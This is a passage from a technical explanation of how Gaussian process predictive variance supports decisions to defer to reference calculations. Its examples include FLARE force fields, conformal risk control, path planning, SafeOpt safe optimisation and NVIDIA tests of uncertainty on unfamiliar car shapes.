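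*Regression* notes that losses in safety-critical applications can be asymmetric. If each unit of underestimation adds 9 to the loss and each unit of overestimation adds 1, the best prediction is the value that a new measurement has a 90% chance of falling below. This value is 1.33 at input 0.5 and 1.35 at input 4. The two predictions are almost equal, although the posterior means are 0.78 and 0.01, because the greater uncertainty at input 4 requires a larger margin above the mean.

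In other cases the cost depends on whether the outcome crosses a limit $L$, such as a temperature that damages a machine. The probability of exceeding it is

$$P(y > L) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{L - m(x)}{\sqrt{v(x) + s_n^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a limit of 2, the probability is 0.2% at input 0.5 and 2.9% at input 4. If the damage costs 100 times as much as deferring, we should defer when the probability is above 1%, which again means accepting input 0.5 and deferring at input 4. A small variance is no reassurance if the mean is close to the limit. With a mean of 1.9 and the same variance as at input 0.5, the probability would be 41%.

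Small probabilities like these are very sensitive to miscalibration. If the errors were twice as large as predicted, the probabilities would be 7.9% and 17%, and the estimate that looked safer would be too low by a factor of more than 30. Papadopoulos's tests showed that the tails can be wrong even when the 95% intervals are about right.

We should use the total variance to decide whether to act on a prediction of a new measurement, because noise causes losses too. To decide where to collect data, we need only the posterior variance $v(x)$. Suppose one input has a posterior variance of 0.05 and a noise variance of 1, while another has 0.5 and 0.01. If deferring incurs a loss of 0.5, we would defer at both inputs, but more data would let us stop deferring only at the second.

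### Calling the reference calculation

Physicists simulate materials by moving atoms in tiny time steps, and each step requires the force on every atom. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but can take more than a minute per step for a few dozen atoms. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) introduced FLARE, a program that predicts the forces with a Gaussian process and runs DFT only when the predictions are too uncertain.

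At each step, FLARE checks whether the posterior standard deviation of any force component exceeds a chosen multiple, usually 1 or 2, of the fitted noise standard deviation. If so, it runs DFT, adds the forces on the most uncertain atoms to the training data, and refits the hyperparameters. In the running example, with a multiple of 1, this rule would accept the prediction at input 0.5, where the posterior standard deviation is 0.295 and the noise standard deviation is 0.316, but would call the reference calculation at input 4.

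In a simulation of 32 aluminium atoms lasting 10 picoseconds, FLARE called DFT often at the start and then rarely. Halfway through, Vandermause and colleagues melted the crystal by suddenly raising the temperature, and the calls became frequent again until the model had learned the liquid. The whole run needed fewer than 100 calls. A longer simulation of a crystal with one missing atom made no calls after the first 400 of its 1,000 picoseconds, and ran over 300 times faster than one using DFT throughout.

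The variance behaved as we would want in these runs, but FLARE's rule does not limit the total error. The "noise" mostly represents forces that a simplified model cannot reproduce, and it rose sharply when the aluminium melted. The threshold rose with it, so the program accepted predictions with greater uncertainty when the model fitted worse.

Users of later versions measure an atom's uncertainty relative to the average over all atoms, and still choose the threshold themselves. The threshold was 0.01 in most runs of *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023) and 0.0001 in *Unbiased Atomistic Predictions of Crystal Dislocation Dynamics using Bayesian Force Fields* (2024), which warns that users need to test such thresholds. The method also works on a larger scale. *Surface roughening in nanoparticle catalysts* (2024) reports 1,764 DFT calculations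 for 6.84 nanoseconds of simulated platinum and carbon monoxide, or about one every 4 picoseconds.

Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) reviewed more than seventy studies of such methods in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*. They found that choosing calculations this way often reduces the number needed by a factor of ten for models of a single material. But they warned that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, and that methods for reliably calibrating them on cases without reference calculations remain largely undeveloped.

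### Setting the threshold from measured errors

*Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picked threshold with one based on measured errors. A pretrained neural network predicts energies and forces, and a second, small model is trained to predict the network's errors from the positions and types of the atoms. DFT handles arrangements of atoms whose predicted error is above the threshold, and the network handles the rest.

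They set the threshold with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to average loss. It works with any score that the user fixes before calibration, so we can illustrate it with a Gaussian process's predictive variance. Suppose we have 99 calibration cases, cap the squared error of each at 1, and want an expected loss of at most 0.1 per case, counting deferred cases as zero. We choose the highest variance threshold that satisfies

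$$\frac{(\text{total capped error of the accepted cases}) + 1}{100} \le 0.1$$

so the accepted calibration cases can have a total error of at most 9. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible error on the new case.

The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but we then have to defer more often. The guarantee also averages over all cases, including deferred ones, so if we defer half of the cases, the accepted predictions can have an average error of 0.2. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases.

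Ryu and colleagues compared their score with scores based on the disagreement within a committee of several networks, a common measure of uncertainty in this field. With the threshold set to leave at most 30% of the expected error, their score selected 7% and 14% fewer arrangements for DFT calculations than the committee-based scores did. The advantage was largest when the user's version of DFT differed from the one used to generate the networks' training data, because all the networks then make similar errors, which their disagreement does not reveal.

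### Planning measurements in advance

Because the posterior variance does not depend on the observed values when the hyperparameters are fixed, we can also choose measurements in advance so that it ends up below a limit everywhere. Jakkala, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty*, use this to plan short routes for robots that map quantities such as the depth of a lake. A single measurement at $c$ brings the posterior variance at $x$ down to a target $\tau$ if and only if

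$$|k(c, x)| \ge \sqrt{(k(x, x) - \tau)(k(c, c) + s_n^2)}$$

In the running example with a target of 0.5, the covariance must be at least 0.74, so each measurement covers the inputs within 0.77 units of it. The measurements at 0 and 1 cover everything from −0.77 to 1.77. We could extend the coverage to input 4 by adding measurements at 2.5 and 4. Further measurements never raise the posterior variance, so a plan that covers each point with at least one measurement meets the target, though it may use more measurements than necessary.

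One of the planners repeatedly picks the location that covers the most uncovered points, then finds a short route through all the chosen locations. On real elevation data, it met the variance target with 87 measurement locations and a 210-metre route. An older method with the same kind of guarantee needed 437 locations and a 784-metre route because it used one short length-scale everywhere, while the new planner's kernel let the length-scale vary across the map.

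The highest posterior variance was 0.34 for the new planner and 0.32 for the older one, both below the target of 0.43. But their mean squared errors were 0.22 and 0.11 respectively, and the older planner had collected much more data. Limiting the variance is therefore not the same as limiting the error.

In a trial on a lake, a robot boat strayed from its planned path but still met its variance target. Meeting the target shows that the boat took suitable readings, not that the depth map was accurate. Jakkala and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the kernel being right and applies only to a finite set of points.

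### Exploring without crossing a limit

Deferring is harder when the only way to learn about an input is to try it. An engineer tuning a machine may want to find the best setting without ever testing a dangerous one. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt for such problems. It tries a setting only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above a safety limit $h$:

$$m(x) - \beta\sqrt{v(x)} \ge h$$

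The search begins with a few settings that the user knows to be safe. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which uses the method to tune the parameters of a communication network, the algorithm considers safe settings that might be the best or might reveal further safe settings, and tries the most uncertain of them.

Suppose the function in the running example must stay above 0. With $\beta = 2$, the inputs from 0.11 to 1.36 count as safe. Input 0 does not, even though its measurement was 0.5, because its lower bound is −0.08. Input 4 has a lower bound of about −2, so the algorithm would have to approach it gradually.

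*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) states that the constraints hold only if the confidence intervals do. The rigorous multipliers discussed earlier can make these intervals very wide. At input 0.5, the guaranteed interval for a function with a norm of at most 1 was ±1.25. This interval reaches well below zero, so SafeOpt could not try even this input unless the user already knew it was safe.

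SafeOpt programs therefore set the multiplier to a convenient constant like those mentioned earlier, usually 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a critique by Fiedler and colleagues, shows that the resulting intervals fail for a significant share of functions. To see whether this matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function from random safe starting points, and found that it could try unsafe settings. They also point out that users can't tune the multiplier by trial and error, because it is supposed to prevent those errors.

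Even with a correct model, $\beta = 2$ would be too small for long searches. A setting exactly at the edge of the safe region has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If an algorithm tried 50 such settings and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 68%. Real searches also try settings well inside the safe region, and the errors at neighbouring settings are related, so the actual chance would usually be lower.

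Returning to the rigorous multiplier solves the problem only if the user knows a valid bound on the function's norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that experiments with an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

The paper's alternative, LosBO, determines the safe settings from a limit on the function's slope and a limit on the measurement errors. The Gaussian process only helps choose among those settings. If the slope in the running example were at most 1 and the errors at most 0.6, the function would be at least 0.4 at input 1, where the measurement was 1.0, so every input from 0.6 to 1.4 would be safe. These limits are assumptions too, but an engineer is more likely to know how fast a machine's response can change than the norm of a function. The original SafeOpt also used a limit on the slope, but, as *A Multi-Fidelity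 Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes, it applied that limit to the Gaussian process's confidence bounds, so its safety still depended on them.

### Car bodies

The most direct evidence on whether the variance shows when an input is unfamiliar comes from Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA, who tested methods in the company's own PhysicsNeMo software. They trained neural networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface from its shape. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear. The test cars were 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars, which differ most from the training cars.

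One version of the network used Gaussian processes on learned features to produce its output. Another was an ensemble of five separately trained networks and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues rescaled the error bars of both versions using 100 further fastbacks. The detection scores in the table compare the average uncertainty for unfamiliar cars with that for fastbacks, and guessing would again score 0.5.

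| | Fastback | Notchback | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, Gaussian process, raw | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Coverage, Gaussian process, rescaled | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Coverage, ensemble, rescaled | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Detection, Gaussian process, total | | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Detection, Gaussian process, epistemic part | | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Detection, ensemble | | 0.56 | 0.88 |

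The raw Gaussian process intervals were much closer to 95% coverage than the ensemble's, which covered only 68% on fastbacks. But this is weak evidence about the posterior variance, because almost the whole width of the Gaussian process intervals came from the fitted residual variance, a term the ensemble lacked. The epistemic standard deviation was about 9.6% of the total standard deviation, or roughly 1% of the variance.

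This split also helps explain why the total standard deviation rose so little on unfamiliar cars. If the epistemic standard deviation had doubled on estate cars while the residual variance stayed the same, the total would have risen by only 1.4%. In fact, the total and epistemic standard deviations for pressure both rose by about 4%, while the typical error rose by 23.5%. Rescaling can't correct this, because it multiplies the error bars of familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor.

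The Gaussian process was better than the ensemble at finding where on a car's surface the predictions were least accurate. The rank correlation between its total standard deviation and the actual error at different points on the surface was 0.71 to 0.73, compared with about 0.55 for the ensemble. An engineer could reasonably use it to see which parts of a predicted pressure map to doubt, but not to decide whether a new car is too unusual for the model. The ensemble was much better at identifying estate cars as unusual, but it required training and running five networks. Neither method could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks.

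Tangsali and colleagues had a stake in their own software, but these results don't make it look good. Three training runs with different random seeds led to similar conclusions about the Gaussian process's error bars.

### Wings and crashes

Their second test used airflow around wing sections. The training data covered angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the test cases extended up to 2.5 degrees beyond this range at each end. Using the epistemic part of the variance to detect the unfamiliar cases gave a score of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the total variance. We would expect this from theory, since the residual variance is not meant to measure unfamiliarity.

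The variance ranked the cases well, but the error bars were still far too narrow. After rescaling on familiar angles, the root mean square of the standardized residuals was 4.66 on unfamiliar ones, instead of 1. If the residuals were Gaussian, a 95% interval would contain only about a third of the true values. Coverage would be better if a few very large errors accounted for the high figure.

The network also received the angle of attack as an input. Every unfamiliar case had an angle outside the training range, so checking the angle alone would have identified all of them.

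The third test used simulated car crashes, with the thicknesses of 33 components as the design variables. All seven held-out designs were within the range of the training data. In two of them, where the structure mostly rebounded, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.54 times as large as in the other five, but its average uncertainty was about the same. With only seven designs, this is more of a case study than a measurement, but it shows that predictions can be bad even when the inputs are within the range of the training data.

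In *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*, Davis and Renganathan (2026) report a much better result for a wing section with a flap. They corrected a simple airflow program with reference values at seven combinations of settings, then predicted drag, lift and pitching moment at four others. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of the values drawn from their predictions were inside the published 95% intervals. However, they tested only four combinations, and they had already adjusted the model's variance to match intervals of the same kind at the first seven.

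### When the variance stays the same

As the measurements of 5 and −5 showed earlier, surprising observed values leave the variance unchanged when the hyperparameters are fixed.

The variance also stays the same when the function itself changes. Suppose a machine part wears out, and the function in the running example rises by 1 at every input. The model still predicts 0.776 at input 0.5 with a variance of 0.187, but the expected squared error is now 1.187. With a deferral cost of 0.5, we would still accept the prediction, even though its expected squared error is more than twice the deferral cost. No measure of distance from the training data would help, because the input is as close to that data as before.

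The predictive variance also has an upper limit, which is 1.1 in the running example. If deferring incurred a loss of 1.2, we would never defer, even if the function reached 10 at input 4.

Vandermause and colleagues saw this limit when they trained FLARE on slightly disturbed aluminium and tested it on increasingly distorted structures. The average force component was 0.50 electronvolts per ångström in the training structure and 28.6 in the most distorted ones. The epistemic uncertainty rose at first but levelled off once the atoms had moved by more than about 20% of the crystal spacing, so it greatly underestimated the error. FLARE's rule would still have called DFT, because it only required the uncertainty to be above the noise level. But an engineer using the variance to calculate the probability of a dangerous force would have been badly misled.

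The variance can even be small at inputs that are obviously new if, as discussed earlier, a neural network maps them onto familiar features.

### Checks that use the outcomes

Standardized residuals can reveal many of these problems because they compare predictions with observations. For the training data, we can add up the squared entries of $b$ from the Cholesky calculation, which gives $y^T C^{-1} y$. If the model is right, this sum averages $n$. In the running example, where $n = 2$, the sum is 0.91 for the measurements 0.5 and 1.0, and 101 for 5 and −5. But if we fit the common factor for the signal and noise variances by maximum likelihood, the sum is always exactly $n$, so we need new data for a useful check.

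New outcomes can also reveal a change in the function. After the machine part wears out, the next reading at input 0.5 will be, on average, 2.3 predicted standard deviations above the model's prediction. One reading is weak evidence. Averaging several at the same input helps only to a limited extent, because they all share the model's original error in the function value. Even for a correct model, the average standardized residual at input 0.5 would typically settle about 0.68 away from zero.

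We can avoid this by updating the model after each reading and comparing the next reading with the new prediction. The standardized residuals are then independent if the model is right. However, the updates also make the change harder to detect. After five readings at input 0.5, the model's prediction there would already include about 81% of the rise, and later residuals would look almost normal. Its predictions would by then combine data from two different functions. It therefore makes sense to keep a copy of the original model for comparison.

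Averages can also hide failures that occur in only a few cases. In the crash study, Tangsali and colleagues checked the rescaled Gaussian process intervals at 185 points around the driver and passenger. Over all seven designs, coverage was 93.3% and the root mean square of the standardized residuals was 0.99, which looks well calibrated. They found the two designs with much larger errors only when they examined each design separately.

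They also propose a growth ratio, which divides the relative increase in uncertainty under a shift by the relative increase in error. A ratio of 1 would mean that both had grown by the same proportion. The Gaussian process had a ratio of 0.84 on estate cars and 0.70 on the unfamiliar wing angles. This is a good test before deployment, but it requires correct answers for the kind of unfamiliar case we expect to meet.

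A deferral rule makes the shortage of correct answers worse, because we learn the outcome when we defer to a measurement or simulation but often not when we accept a prediction. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that data selected in this way are not a fair sample of the cases the model will face. The errors we observe come mostly from inputs where the variance was high, so we can miss the dangerous errors, which occur where it was low.

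The remedy is to check some accepted predictions at random, whatever their variance. This can take many checks if failures are rare. If 1% of the accepted predictions are badly wrong, we need about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
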